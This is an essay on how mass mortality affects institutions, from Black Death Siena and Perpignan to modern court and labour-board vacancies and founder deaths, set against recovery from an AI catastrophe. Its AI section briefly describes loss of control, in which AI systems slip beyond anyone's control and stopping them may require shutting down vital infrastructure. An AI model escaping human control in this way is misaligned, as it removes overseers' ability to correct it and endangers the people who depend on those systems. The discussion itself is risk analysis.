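# How Mass Death Affects Institutions, and What That Implies for Recovery from an AI Catastrophe

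## What do mass mortality, institutional capacity and recovery mean?

Mass mortality is the death of a large share of a population within a few years. Epidemics, famines, wars and earthquakes have all caused it, and in the better-documented cases historians can trace what happened to the survivors' courts, tax offices, hospitals and workshops. Higher death tolls did not consistently do more damage to these institutions. The Black Death, the plague epidemic of the mid-fourteenth century, may have killed half or more of the populations it reached in Eurasia and parts of Africa, according to *Disasters and History*, a survey by historians in the Low Countries. Yet town governments such as those of Siena and Perpignan were working again within months. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed a few per cent of the country's people at most, but it crippled the Haitian state for years.

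The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to what a society can still do. People often conflate several things when they talk about "collapse" and "recovery", and separating them makes most disagreements about catastrophe easier to follow.

### Deaths, capacity and collapse

There is no agreed cut-off for a "large share". Writers on global catastrophic risk often use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough marker, but this is little help in judging losses in a single town or island. Any mortality figure must also state the population and period it covers, because losing a third of a city in one summer places very different demands on whoever is left in charge than losing a third of a kingdom over five years. Some disasters also do great harm while killing almost no one. The American Dust Bowl storms of the 1930s caused virtually no direct deaths, but by the 1940s the worst-hit zones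 had lost up to 75 per cent of their topsoil, and some regions had switched permanently from grain to cattle.

Institutional capacity is what an organisation is able to do, such as collect taxes, hold courts, treat patients or keep water running. Political scientists have worked out the idea most fully for governments. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, define state capacity as the ability to perform core functions, namely defending against outside threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic administration and infrastructure that an economy needs, and raising revenue. The definition leaves out what a government wants to do, so a state that could run a famine relief scheme but chooses not to still has the capacity.

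Societal collapse is a much bigger event, a large and lasting loss of government, trade and specialised work across a whole society. Scholars dispute which losses count. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, summarises the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 definition as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity here includes such things as social ranks, specialised occupations, central control by elites and enforced rules. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* (2024), object to definitions like this. They argue that if flattening a hierarchy is enough, then the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse, and one that most people would celebrate. They instead define collapse as a hard-to-reverse loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic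 needs of most of its people, which include at least water, food and security.

The choice of definition affects how real cases are classified. Both sides in the long argument over the Classic Maya agree that the class of divine kings had dwindled by the end of the period, around 900 to 1000 CE. For Steel and colleagues, that doesn't settle whether the society collapsed. On their account, it collapsed if the population fell because people starved or died in wars, but adapted if people left to look for something better.

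A third usage includes the death toll in the definition of collapse. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who study existential risk, has a reference entry called *Civilizational collapse* that counts a drastic, lasting and nearly worldwide fall in population as collapse in itself. Under that wording, mass death leads to collapse by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates collapse from the death toll, describing it as a large and persistent decline in organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities. The paper proposes no numerical threshold, and argues that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one of them leaves knowledge, coordination and the means of reconstruction intact.

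### Recovery of what, and to what level?

"Recovery" is an even looser term. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, says that writers rarely define it and proposes a purely technological test, under which a civilisation has recovered when it regains the technology to cause its own collapse. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* considers population, science, technology and industry. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would judge a recovery partly by its speed and partly by whether it preserves continuity of government. A society could pass one of these tests in a decade and fail another for centuries. The word is useful only when it means that a specific function has returned to a specific level, such as the population of 1347 or the number of nurses per thousand people before an epidemic.

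England after the Black Death shows how far the measures of recovery can diverge. Its population did not regain the pre-plague level until the seventeenth century. Real wages, meaning what a day's pay would buy, rose over the decades after the plague, because the disease had killed workers but left the land, tools and buildings intact. Real wages are only a rough stand-in for output per person. The economy as a whole shrank, women seem to have gained less than men, and historians have argued since the nineteenth century over whether this was a golden age for labour. The Crown went on legislating, and in 1351 Parliament passed the Statute of Labourers, which tried to hold wages at their pre-plague rates. England's recovery therefore took a few years if measured by working government and nearly three centuries if measured by population, while real wages suggest that the surviving labourers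 ended up better off than before.

It is also hard to prove that a society will never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to rebuild by a given date does not show that it never will. A claim of permanent loss needs a reason why the society could not rebuild later.

### How historians and political scientists measure capacity

Hanson and Sigman divide state capacity into three parts: extractive (raising revenue), coercive (keeping order and defending territory) and administrative (making policy, delivering services and regulating commerce). They treat capacity as something that can't be observed directly, and use a statistical model to estimate it from many imperfect indicators for each country and year from 1960 to 2015. No such estimates exist for the fourteenth century, or for individual hospitals or water companies. For most disasters, the evidence is a few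 simple data series on taxes collected, court sessions held, staff in post and services delivered.

Tax revenue is the most popular measure of institutional capacity. To collect taxes, officials must reach the population, keep records of who owes what, find trustworthy people to handle the money, and compel those who refuse to pay. A government that can still do this after a disaster can probably do much else. But revenue can also fall for reasons unrelated to capacity. A tax on each person brings in less when there are fewer people, however diligent the collectors, and a ruler may excuse a stricken province from paying. Hanson and Sigman warn against confusing a state that cannot use its power with one that has decided not to.

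Counts of court sessions need a similar correction for population. If a town of 10,000 people holds 100 sessions a year, then loses half its people and holds 60, the number of sessions has fallen by 40 per cent, but sessions per thousand inhabitants have risen from 10 to 12. That may still be too few, since every death may leave an estate to settle.

A staff list can be full even after an institution has lost many experienced people, because novices may have filled their posts. It helps to know the replacement rate, the number of trained people who enter a profession each year to replace those who leave or die. Counts of services can also mislead, because they depend on more than an institution's capacity. Brambor et al. observe in *The Lay of the Land* that scholars often infer capacity from results such as high vaccination rates or low violent crime, and that few available measures avoid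 this entirely. Yet vaccinations may drop because frightened patients stay at home, or hold steady because a foreign charity has taken over the clinics even though the health ministry has collapsed.

All these series depend on written records, and keeping records is part of administrative capacity. A disaster that kills clerks or burns archives therefore prevents or destroys the recording of its effects. The problem is worst for the deaths themselves. Few places took regular censuses before the nineteenth century, so historians of Europe rely on church burial registers, which can show a surge in burials but seldom what share of the population died. People on the margins of society are often missing from the counts, and even today registration can break down in places such as refugee camps. Where population counts do exist, they may be decades apart, and a later count does not show how much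 of a city's regrowth came from births and how much from migration.

Surviving records can mislead in either direction. A gap in a court register may mean that the court closed, that the clerk died and the judges carried on without notes, or that damp damaged the volume two hundred years later, so treating every gap as a breakdown exaggerates collapse. But the fullest archives tend to come from places that kept working, so a history written only from them will make societies look sturdier than they were. The best protection is a second source produced by a different body, such as private contracts to compare with the tax rolls.

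### What makes one disaster unlike another

Disasters differ in what they destroy. *Disasters and History* contrasts the Black Death, which killed people but left capital untouched, with most floods, which wreck property but kill few people, and the most severe earthquakes, which kill many people and wreck property. Survivors of a plague therefore have more land, tools and houses per person than before, while survivors of an earthquake may have hardly any. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755, with the tsunami and fire that followed, made two-thirds of the city uninhabitable and cost between a third and a half of Portugal's yearly output.

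An institution's capacity after mass death depends on what share of people died, how quickly they died and who they were, as well as on damage to buildings and equipment. An office that loses a tenth of its staff each year for five years can train successors as it goes, but not if the same people die in a month. Selective mortality means that deaths fall more heavily on one group, such as officials or doctors, than on the population as a whole. When an earthquake hit Catania in Sicily in 1693, the clergy had gathered in the city's churches for an important ceremony, and 62 per cent of them reportedly died. In early modern Europe, epidemics that mainly killed the urban poor changed the economy relatively little because new migrants took the same work, while an epidemic that killed people of every rank could destroy skills that a city struggled to replace.

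Outside help is the feature people most easily overlook. It means the people, goods, money or skills that reach a society from places the disaster spared. After epidemics, migration let some cities regain or exceed their former populations within a few years, while others nearby shrank. A city's recovery may therefore come partly from the villages around it losing people.

The характеристics of a shock alone do not determine its outcome. *Disasters and History* stresses that the same hazard did very different damage in different societies, and that similar relief institutions produced different results depending on who controlled them and in whose interest. After the 1949 famine in southern Nyasaland, now Malawi, peasants knew that sorghum withstands drought better than maize, but colonial policy favoured cash crops and largely prevented them from acting on this knowledge.

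### Five assumptions about collapse and recovery

Most predictions about what would follow a great catastrophe rest on at least one of five assumptions, which are often unstated. These assumptions can be tested against the historical cases.

1. Collapse follows once a certain share of the population has died. Cold War planners of nuclear war worked with figures of this kind. If the assumption holds, societies that lost similar shares should have met similar fates.

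2. Losing a few key people is enough. On this view the total matters less than who is in it, and a society whose judges, engineers or ministers die will seize up even if nearly everyone else lives.

3. One failed sector brings down the rest. This is cascading failure, a process in which the failure of one part causes others to fail, so that the total damage exceeds the first loss. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, applies a related idea to AI: harms such as disinformation and concentrated power could make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to take seriously, not that it is inevitable.

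4. Survivors cannot regain lost skills in time. The worry is sharpest for tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and example and never fully write down. A great deal hangs on "in time", since a skill that takes ten years to rebuild is no use to a water system that will fail in one.

5. Survivors rebuild, because they always have. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a passage that the essay *Exaggerating the risks* quotes with approval, takes past plague as a reason to think that civilisation would probably come through similar death rates even if they were worldwide. The step from "regional" to "worldwide" carries most of the weight here, because a worldwide disaster might leave no unharmed places to send help.

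### Why AI brings the question back

People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether humanity could recover from a catastrophe that fell short of extinction. One such catastrophe is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a situation in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and regaining control is either impossible or possible only at extreme cost. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. Gruetzemacher adds that the remedy could itself do enormous damage, since stopping such systems might require shutting down networks and power supplies that people depend on to live. A 2015 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell offers the guess that full recovery from a global catastrophe is significantly more likely than not, but acknowledges that history has essentially no precedent for the death of a substantial fraction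 of the world's population. Arepo is far more pessimistic. In his simple model, a civilisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year until it spreads to other stars and is safe. If that takes 40 more years, it has a 96 per cent chance of getting through. If it collapses first, and its successor progresses sixteen times more slowly because it has poorer ores and less fuel, the successor faces 1,920 dangerous years and the chance drops to about 15 per cent. On these assumptions, a single collapse is nearly as bad as extinction. The factor of sixteen is a guess, and Arepo admits that even its order of magnitude is hard to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors would never manage to reorganise and rebuild.

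## How can many deaths stop an institution from working?

Most institutions can lose some of their staff and keep working. They stop when deaths remove something they cannot do without, such as the last person who knows how to do a job, the person whose signature makes a decision valid, or the money for wages. These losses can happen at very different death tolls, which helps explain why the share of people who died predicts so little about whether an institution will keep working.

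### Empty posts and broken teams

The simplest damage is an empty post, and how much it matters depends on how the staff divide the work. Suppose an office has five clerks in a town where half of all people die at random. If any one clerk can do all the work, the office stops only if all five die. The chance of that is (1/2)^5, or 3.1 per cent, so the office will almost certainly keep going. If each clerk instead does a job none of the others can do, the office stays intact only if all five live. The chance of that is also 3.1 per cent, so the office will almost certainly be unable to do some of its work.

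Many committees and courts fall in between because they can act with a majority of their members. The table gives the odds for a five-member body at three mortality levels.

| Share of people who die | Nobody left | At least three left | All five left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.001% | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| One third | 0.4% | 79.0% | 13.2% |
| One half | 3.1% | 50.0% | 3.1% |

An office that needs all its staff can stop working long before half the town has died. When a tenth of people die, about 41 per cent of such offices lose somebody they can't spare, while an office that needs only one of its clerks would hardly be affected. This arithmetic gives no single death toll at which institutions in general fail.

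The calculation assumes that the clerks' deaths are independent. In practice colleagues work in the same rooms and infect one another, and one falling roof can kill them all, as happened to the clergy of Catania. If the five clerks always live or die together, the office that needs only one of them fails half the time instead of 3.1 per cent of the time. In a milder case, half the towns in a region lose 80 per cent of their people and the other half lose 20 per cent. Average mortality is still one half, but the chance that an office has nobody left rises to 16.4 per cent. Spare staff protect an office much less when they all face the same danger. The share of offices that lose nobody also rises to 16.4 per cent in this region, and those offices might lend people to the rest.

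When a tenth of judgeships in United States federal trial courts were empty, prosecutors dismissed more cases and more defendants pleaded guilty, according to Yang (2016) in *Resource Constraints and the Criminal Justice System*. Yang used judges' deaths and the dates they qualified for a pension to identify vacancies unrelated to how busy a court was. An earlier draft, which covered all 433 vacancies between 1999 and 2010, put the rise in dismissals at between 3 and 14 per cent. It found no significant increase in delays, and the courts kept up because less work reached them.

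The local trial court in Washington, D.C., seems to have coped less well. CBS News' *Trump's crime crackdown highlights judge vacancy crisis* counted 13 vacancies there, and D.C. Witness' *DC Courts Face Crisis Waiting For Judicial Appointments* lists 62 judgeships in total, so about a fifth of the posts were empty. FOX 5 DC's *Judicial vacancies in DC courts result in delays and increased workloads* reported a 200-day delay in criminal cases compared with 2019, and half as many cases closed. The pandemic began after 2019, so the vacancies probably explain only part of the slowdown. Still, prosecutors may not be able to offset a shortage of a fifth of the judges by dropping cases.

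A team can also stop working while most of its posts are filled. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms in which nobody had died. Colleagues in the same occupation earned more afterwards, which suggests that employers were paying to keep anyone who could do the dead worker's job. But when a manager or specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less. An electrician's death, for example, may make the other electricians more valuable and leave the plasterers with less to do. Jäger and Heining estimate from these wage changes that replacing a worker cost a firm about two years of that worker's pay, far more than the month or so usually estimated from surveys of hiring and training costs. Their estimate falls to about one year's pay if some of the extra earnings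 came from longer hours.

### Even and selective mortality

An epidemic that kills half of all doctors may also kill half of their patients. Suppose a region has a million people and 2,000 doctors, or two per thousand. If half of each group die, 1,000 doctors remain for 500,000 people, which is still two per thousand. In general, the number of doctors per head is multiplied by

(1 − share of doctors who die) ÷ (1 − share of the population who die).

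If doctors and the population as a whole survive at the same rate, the factor is 1, however high the death toll. Selective mortality moves it away from 1. If 70 per cent of doctors die while the population loses half, the factor is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the region goes from 2 doctors per thousand people to 1.2. A disease that killed only a tenth of the population but half of the doctors would leave 1.1 per thousand, so by this measure it would do more harm to medical care than the first epidemic.

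Doctors per head understates the damage, though. Fewer doctors cover the same territory, so patients have to travel farther, and a village that had one midwife may now have none. Some work, such as maintaining a sea wall, does not shrink with the population at all. Each person also needs more care than usual while the epidemic lasts.

### Lost authority, lost revenue and absence

Some institutions stop working even though many capable staff are alive, because nobody left has the legal power to make decisions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labour law in the United States, has five seats and needs at least three members to rule on cases. Its vacancies in recent years came from politics rather than death, but the legal effect is the same. For more than two years from 2007, the board had only two members, who decided almost 600 cases, according to Jones Day's *New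 Process Steel, L.P. v. NLRB* (2010). The Supreme Court then ruled five to four that two members could not lawfully decide cases, as SCOTUSblog's *New Process Steel v. National Labor Relations Board* records, and this invalidated all their decisions.

The board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump fired a member, and went 345 days without one, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. Regional offices continued to investigate some complaints and hold union elections, The National Law Review reported, but the board could not issue final decisions. Its backlog had reached 500 cases before the end of the year, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Mountain of Work*. Two new members took office in January 2026, and the Senate approved another in August (Wiessner 2026, *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican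 control*).

If half of all people died at random, a full board of this kind would have an even chance of keeping its quorum. If it lost its quorum, the president would have to nominate new members and the Senate would have to confirm them. Deaths would have affected the presidency and the Senate too, so the board might have to wait until both could act.

Lost revenue can close an office even if its staff are alive and authorized to act. Suppose a town collects one coin a year from each of 10,000 taxpayers and spends 5,000 on wages and 5,000 on debt interest and the upkeep of its walls. If half the taxpayers die, revenue falls to 5,000. Interest and upkeep use up all of it, leaving nothing to pay the surviving clerks, who may also want higher wages because workers are now scarce. To pay them, the town could raise taxes, neglect the walls or stop paying its creditors.

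The institution could also try to borrow, but lenders may be wary if they were relying on someone who has died. Medeiros (2021) matched Brazilian records of loans to young firms with records of their founders' deaths. A founder's death raised the probability of default by 7 percentage points, mainly where the founder had also managed the firm.

People also miss work because they are ill, nursing a relative or afraid of infection. If nobody in the five-person office has died, but each clerk independently stays at home one day in five, all five are present on only about a third of days, which are the only days the office can work if it needs all of them. Illness also keeps people away from work for longer than they spend in hospital. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020), a study of Danish firms, found that employees who had spent four to six days in hospital missed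 an average of 39 days of work a year, compared with seven for those who had not been in hospital.

Bereavement also harms performance. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010) found that a death in a chief executive's close family reduced the firm's operating return on assets, a measure of profitability, by 0.7 percentage points. The death of a child had the largest estimated effect, followed by that of a spouse. The effect of fear is harder to isolate because attendance records don't show whether an employee stayed home to avoid infection or to nurse a parent. But most absences end, so an office that closes because of them can reopen without training replacements.

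### How long does it take to replace trained staff?

A dead specialist's post may stay empty for years. How long depends on the replacement rate, and a simple model shows why the wait can be so long:

dS/dt = T − aS

Here S is the number of trained staff, T is the number who enter the profession each year, and a is the share of staff who leave each year through retirement, ordinary death or a change of job. The left-hand side is the rate at which S changes. In a profession with S = 1,000, a = 3 per cent and T = 30, thirty people enter and thirty leave each year, so the total holds steady.

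Now a disaster kills 500 of them. Thirty people still enter each year, but only 15 leave at first, so the profession grows by about 15 in the first year. As it grows, more people leave and the growth slows. After t years the number of staff is

S(t) = 1,000 − 500e^(−0.03t),

and half the gap is still open after about 23 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.03). A tenth of it remains after 77 years. With a constant intake, the pace of recovery depends only on a, so professions with long careers, which look the most stable in normal times, take the longest to refill.

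If the intake doubles to 60 a year, the profession grows towards 2,000 members and passes 1,000 after 13.5 years, assuming the extra recruits are ready at once. If they need six years of training and the usual 30 people qualify each year in the meantime, the profession reaches 1,000 after about 17.6 years.

The most serious limit may be that teachers die too. If the intake falls by half along with the staff, 15 people enter and 15 leave each year, and the profession stays at 500 indefinitely. To produce 60 newcomers a year, the 500 survivors must each train four times as many people as before. If they train only twice as many, the profession grows by 3 per cent a year and takes 23 years to return to 1,000.

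The profession may not need to return to 1,000 practitioners. If practitioners died at the same rate as everyone else, the remaining 500 serve half as many people, and the ratio is the same as before. The long wait to rebuild their numbers does the most harm when practitioners died at a higher rate than the people they serve, or when the work does not shrink with the population.

Appointments can be slow even when there are plenty of qualified candidates. Yang notes that filling an empty federal judgeship in the United States took four months on average in the 1920s, but more than 20 months by the 2000s. Yang attributes much of the delay to ideological differences between presidents and senators.

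### What happens to a firm when its owner or manager dies?

Economists have measured how much one person matters to a firm by studying firms whose owner or manager died. A death is usually unrelated to how the business was doing. Companies often replace a boss when they are already in trouble, so simply comparing firms that changed their boss with firms that didn't would be misleading.

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) examined 16,127 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2007, each majority-owned by a single founder. In 205 of them, the founder died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide matched each of these firms with a similar one that started in the same year and whose founder lived, and compared the pairs before and after the death. Losing the founder reduced the firms' survival by about 25 per cent and doubled their probability of bankruptcy. The firms showed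 no sign of catching up after four or five years, although Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a rebound.

Their published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. The main harm to small start-ups was closure, while larger ones mostly stopped growing, and their sales fell by about 60 per cent on average. The larger sample includes anyone who held at least a tenth of the shares at the start, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, and the effect was weaker for founders who had only invested money.

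The deaths of chief executives in a broader range of firms did less lasting harm. In a 2010 study, Bennedsen and colleagues examined 1,015 such deaths in Denmark. Return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points, from a normal level of roughly 8 per cent, but the difference had disappeared by the third year. They found no robust effect when a board member died. In a 2020 study of hospital stays, they found that a ten-day stay by the chief executive cut profitability by 5.8 per cent, or half a percentage point. The effect for other senior managers was about half as large.

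Founders' deaths might do more damage than those of other chief executives because changing leaders disrupts a young firm. Becker and Hvide checked this by comparing chief executives who had founded their firms with those who had not, and the founders' deaths did much more damage. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* (2021) describes research by Choi, Goldschlag, Haltiwanger and Kim in which the deaths of important early employees also did lasting harm to young firms.

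A founder is also not always the best person to run the firm. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) studied American start-ups that had raised venture capital. They used changes in state laws that affected how easily executives could move between employers, and found that replacing the founder improved performance. But the investors in those cases could choose when to replace the founder and look for a successor beforehand, which they can't do when a founder dies suddenly.

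These studies partly support the assumption that losing a few key people is enough, at least for young firms. But each examines one death at a time in an otherwise intact society, with a labour market full of possible successors. *Are Executives in Short Supply?* (Sauvagnat and Schivardi, 2023) found that when an executive of an Italian firm died prematurely, the firm's performance dropped significantly only in places where few executives worked in the same industry. In those places, return on assets fell by 1.8 percentage points, against an average of 4 per cent, and took four years to recover. The replacements had less education and experience, and were more likely to leave within a few years.

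Mass death would make executives scarce almost everywhere. An Italian executive under sixty has about a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so a disaster that killed half of them within a year would cause about 500 times the usual number of deaths and halve the pool of candidates. Firms could then fill many posts only by hiring from one another, which would leave other firms with vacancies. Jäger and Heining also found that each additional replacement costs more when a firm is hiring many people at once. The studies of single deaths therefore probably understate what a firm would lose.

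Findings about individual firms may overstate what society would lose. When one bakery closes after its founder's death, its customers can go to another, and after a mass disaster the rival bakeries will have suffered as well. If a bakery shrinks relative to its competitors, the total supply of bread may not change. This reasoning doesn't apply to a region's only court or waterworks. A firm's closure may also harm its suppliers, which is a separate problem.

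### What keeps an institution going?

The most direct protection is to have more than one person who can do each job. If two people know each of the five specialist jobs in the small office, the chance that every job is still covered after half the staff have died rises from 3.1 to 23.7 per cent. With three people per job, it rises to 51.3 per cent. These arrangements require paying ten or fifteen people instead of five. Teaching five clerks to do one another's jobs is cheaper and leaves only a 3.1 per cent chance that nobody can do the work, although a lone survivor will be very slow.

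Retired people are another reserve. Older federal judges in the United States can take "senior status", which opens their seat to a successor but lets them keep hearing cases. Yang reports that they carry 63 per cent of a full caseload on average. One of the two people who restored the labour board's quorum in 2026 was a former board lawyer who came out of retirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026). A disease that mainly killed the old would destroy this reserve first. Relatives can be a similar reserve for a business. In Becker and Hvide's 2015 study, firms that a family member had co-owned from the start seemed to withstand the founder's death better, though they made up less than 6 per cent of the sample.

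Substitutes may keep up the volume of work while its quality falls. The Marshall Project's *What Happens When There Aren't Enough Judges to Go Around* (2016) cites a Brennan Center for Justice study in which judicial vacancies led judges to spend less time on each case. Law clerks handled some prisoners' petitions that judges would normally have decided.

Written rules let a newcomer take over work without having learned it from the person who died. Becker and Hvide give the example of a small restaurant. Once the founder has chosen the location, menu and staff, someone else may be able to run it just as well. Their results suggest this is less true of some businesses, because founders' deaths did more harm in industries with highly educated founders or heavy spending on research. Rules can also set out in advance who may act when a decision-maker is missing. The labour board continued some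 of its work through 2025 because it had formally delegated some of its powers, though no delegation allowed it to decide cases.

Promotion from below keeps senior posts filled and moves the vacancies to jobs that are quicker to learn. In an office with one chief, five deputies and 25 clerks, if half the staff die at random, there is only a 1 in 64 chance that the chief and all five deputies die. The 15 or 16 survivors can fill the six senior posts, which leaves nine or ten people to do the work of 25 clerks. It is less certain how readily real organisations promote people this way. Jäger and Heining looked for chains of promotion in small German firms after a worker's death. They found that long-run pay rises were, if anything, larger for colleagues who had earned more than the dead worker than for those who had earned less.

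An institution can also do less. Yang found that the cases American prosecutors turned away when judges were scarce were mostly drug cases, so the remaining judges had more time for other crimes. Yang considers this partly a benefit, since some weak cases may never have deserved a trial, but notes that it may also weaken deterrence. Deadlines also affect which cases are delayed. Federal law limits how long a criminal defendant can wait for trial but sets no such limit for civil suits, so civil cases wait when there are too few judges.

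## What happened to European governments during the Black Death?

The Black Death reached Europe through the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) estimates that it killed 30 to 50 per cent of the people of Europe and the Middle East over the next five years. The same survey puts the toll at about 60 per cent in Venice and Florence and 30 to 40 per cent in Genoa and Pisa, while Milan was comparatively unscathed. Bigger or busier cities did not consistently fare worse. In England about half the population died in 1348 and 1349.

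The plague killed people but left buildings and tools intact, so it comes closer than most disasters to showing how deaths alone affect a government. The evidence comes from a few places where officials or notaries continued to keep records, and Siena's are among the most complete.

### Siena in the summer of 1348

Siena was a self-governing city in Tuscany with more than 50,000 people, and perhaps twice as many lived in the countryside it ruled. A board of nine magistrates, drawn from an oligarchy of merchants and bankers, had headed the government since 1287, and a City Council of 450 men voted on the board's proposals. *The Impact of the Black Death upon Sienese Government and Society* (Bowsky, 1964) reconstructs what happened from the council's minutes and the treasury's accounts.

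The council met regularly until 11 April 1348. Its notary then began a heading for 16 April and left the following pages blank. At the next recorded session, on 2 June, the councillors closed the civil courts until September by 178 votes to 46. Bowsky slightly doubts that this was a real vote, but if it was, nearly half of the council was still attending in the middle of the epidemic. The wool industry had almost completely shut down, and nobody was bringing oil into the city to sell. The minutes then stop again until 15 August, when regular sessions resumed.

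Siena's government continued to function in some form during the epidemic, although the council's minutes record no sessions for ten weeks. Later entries mention a session in that period, on 13 June, when the council set aside 1,000 gold florins for the sick and poor and permanently banned legal gambling. It lifted the ban in December because it needed the tax revenue. The treasury, which kept separate books, was still making payments in June, including one to the men distributing the 1,000 florins. It also paid the salary of a guard named Agnolo di Tura, who may be the chronicler of that name. The chronicler wrote that he had buried his five children with his own hands. The notary who had taken the council's minutes for decades died in the epidemic, which could explain why some sessions are missing from the minutes.

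Many officials died. One group of nine magistrates lost four members, and two of the four heads of the treasury died. When the council resumed, much of its early business was about staffing. On 15 August it ordered officials to strike the dead from the list of men eligible to join the Nine. A week later it opened two senior finance posts to laymen. Monks had always held them, but the monasteries no longer had enough monks even for their own services. On 30 August it cut its own size by a third and lowered its quorum, so 120 councillors could do what had once required 200. In September it let country districts choose their own administrators until the new year, because so many of the notaries who normally did the job had died.

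Siena's council rewrote its own rules within about two weeks of resuming regular sessions, whereas the American labour board that lost its quorum in 2025 had to wait for a president and a Senate to act. Bowsky compared the Nine's minutes from late 1347 with those from autumn 1351 and found the same kinds of business in the same format, with only a few indirect signs of the disaster.

### How Siena paid for its government

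Siena's finances recovered quickly. From 1349 to 1352 the treasury spent about 210,000 lire every six months, roughly the same rate as in the three years before the plague. Each new set of treasurers inherited a smaller debt than the last, and by 1353 the budget nearly balanced.

Siena kept its revenue up by taking more from each survivor. It raised indirect taxes, doubling many of them, and charged residents a quarter more for the salt they had to buy from the city. It also demanded forced loans from the rich more often than before, collecting over 75,000 lire in the second half of 1351 alone. Criminals could settle their fines at a discount, and a payment of 600 gold florins would cancel a death sentence. In the first half of 1349, 635 people paid more than 23,600 lire under this scheme. Revenue is the usual measure of state capacity, but it overstates how well Siena came through the plague.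 The forced loans added to the city's debt, and its money bought less labour than before. The six-month salary of the podestà, a senior magistrate hired from outside the city, rose from 5,500 lire in 1348 to 8,000 in 1354.

Trained people were harder to find than money. The shortage of judges and notaries lasted until at least 1355. Notaries could earn so much from private clients that they avoided public posts. In 1352 the council began fining them 20 lire for each post they refused, and it let clergymen practise as notaries despite a long-standing ban. In 1354 it gave the Nine power to draft notaries for service in the countryside.

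The countryside suffered more lasting damage. Most mills were still idle in February 1349. The village of Sassoforte had 160 men before the plague and 50 in 1353, partly because people had moved away. Siena cancelled a third of the rural districts' tax for 1348, and in 1350 it ordered a new assessment of what each district could pay, because some had lost a few people and others had lost everyone. Siena's government must have been working reasonably well to attempt this.

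### Did the plague bring down Siena's regime?

The Nine lost power in March 1355, when the emperor Charles IV came to Siena and a revolution broke out. Bowsky argues that the plague did not directly cause their fall but greatly enlarged the opposition. Inheritances had made some people rich while debts had ruined others, and immigrants had moved into the empty houses. Neither the new rich nor the newcomers had much reason to respect the Nine's privileges. In September 1349 the bankers at the core of the regime lost their monopoly on guaranteeing the businessmen who collected the city's taxes. In 1351 a proposal to widen the group from which the Nine were chosen reached the council floor for the first time in fifteen years. It failed by 82 votes to 45, although the council approved more than 99 per cent of the proposals it considered.

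The argument is plausible, but part of it rests on thin evidence, and the plague was probably one of several causes. Bowsky infers the wave of poorer immigrants from indirect signs, such as new city gates and the early end of wage controls, because people of that rank seldom appear in the documents. Some of the discontent was also older than the plague. The sponsor of the failed 1351 proposal had put a similar one to a lesser council in November 1347. In 1354 a mercenary captain, Fra Moriale, extorted so much from the city that the treasury spent over 300,000 lire in six months, the most in its history.

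The revolution replaced the rulers but left much of the administration in place. The treasury kept operating under the new regime, and its accounts from late 1355 again list a guard named Agnolo di Tura.

### Counting the lawyers of Perpignan

Siena's records describe in detail what the government did, but they are vague about what share of its staff died. Emery (1967), in *The Black Death of 1348 in Perpignan*, found a way to estimate the share of deaths in one profession. Perpignan, now in southern France, then belonged to the king of Aragon. It has no council records like Siena's, but about 500 registers survive in which fourteenth-century notaries recorded loans, sales and wills. Each document names its scribe and witnesses, so scribes and lawyers appear repeatedly.

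Emery identified 125 scribes and lawyers who were alive in 1346 or 1347, and later documents showed only 45 of them alive after 1348. The other 80 make up 64 per cent of the group, but some would have died anyway, since about 9.8 per cent of such men disappeared over three years in normal times. Subtracting that leaves 54.2 per cent, or 68 men, as victims of the plague. At the normal rate, about 117 of the 125 should still have been alive when the plague arrived, so it killed an estimated 58 per cent of them.

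This is Emery's lower estimate. Fifteen of the 45 survivors do not appear in any document from 1346 or 1347, and some of them were probably working elsewhere when the plague struck. Excluding those fifteen raises the death rate to 68 per cent. Any man who left town for good would be wrongly counted as dead, but there cannot have been many, since later documents confirm that 42 of the 80 missing men had died by the end of 1350.

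The profession lost even more experience than these figures suggest. None of the twelve men who had practised for thirty years or more survived, compared with 23 of the 48 who had started within the previous ten years. Some of the old men had come back to help. Raimundus Imberti, a scribe since at least 1317, had rarely appeared in the years just before the plague, but he wrote a will on 29 May 1348 and was dead by mid-September.

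Normal business in Perpignan stopped on about 12 April, and there are almost no documents from the next two weeks. Then scribes went back to work. At least 63 wills date from mid-April to the end of June, and each needed a scribe and at least five witnesses. The first record of a court sitting after the outbreak began is from 7 June, when people were still dying of plague, and there are fourteen more references to courts in July.

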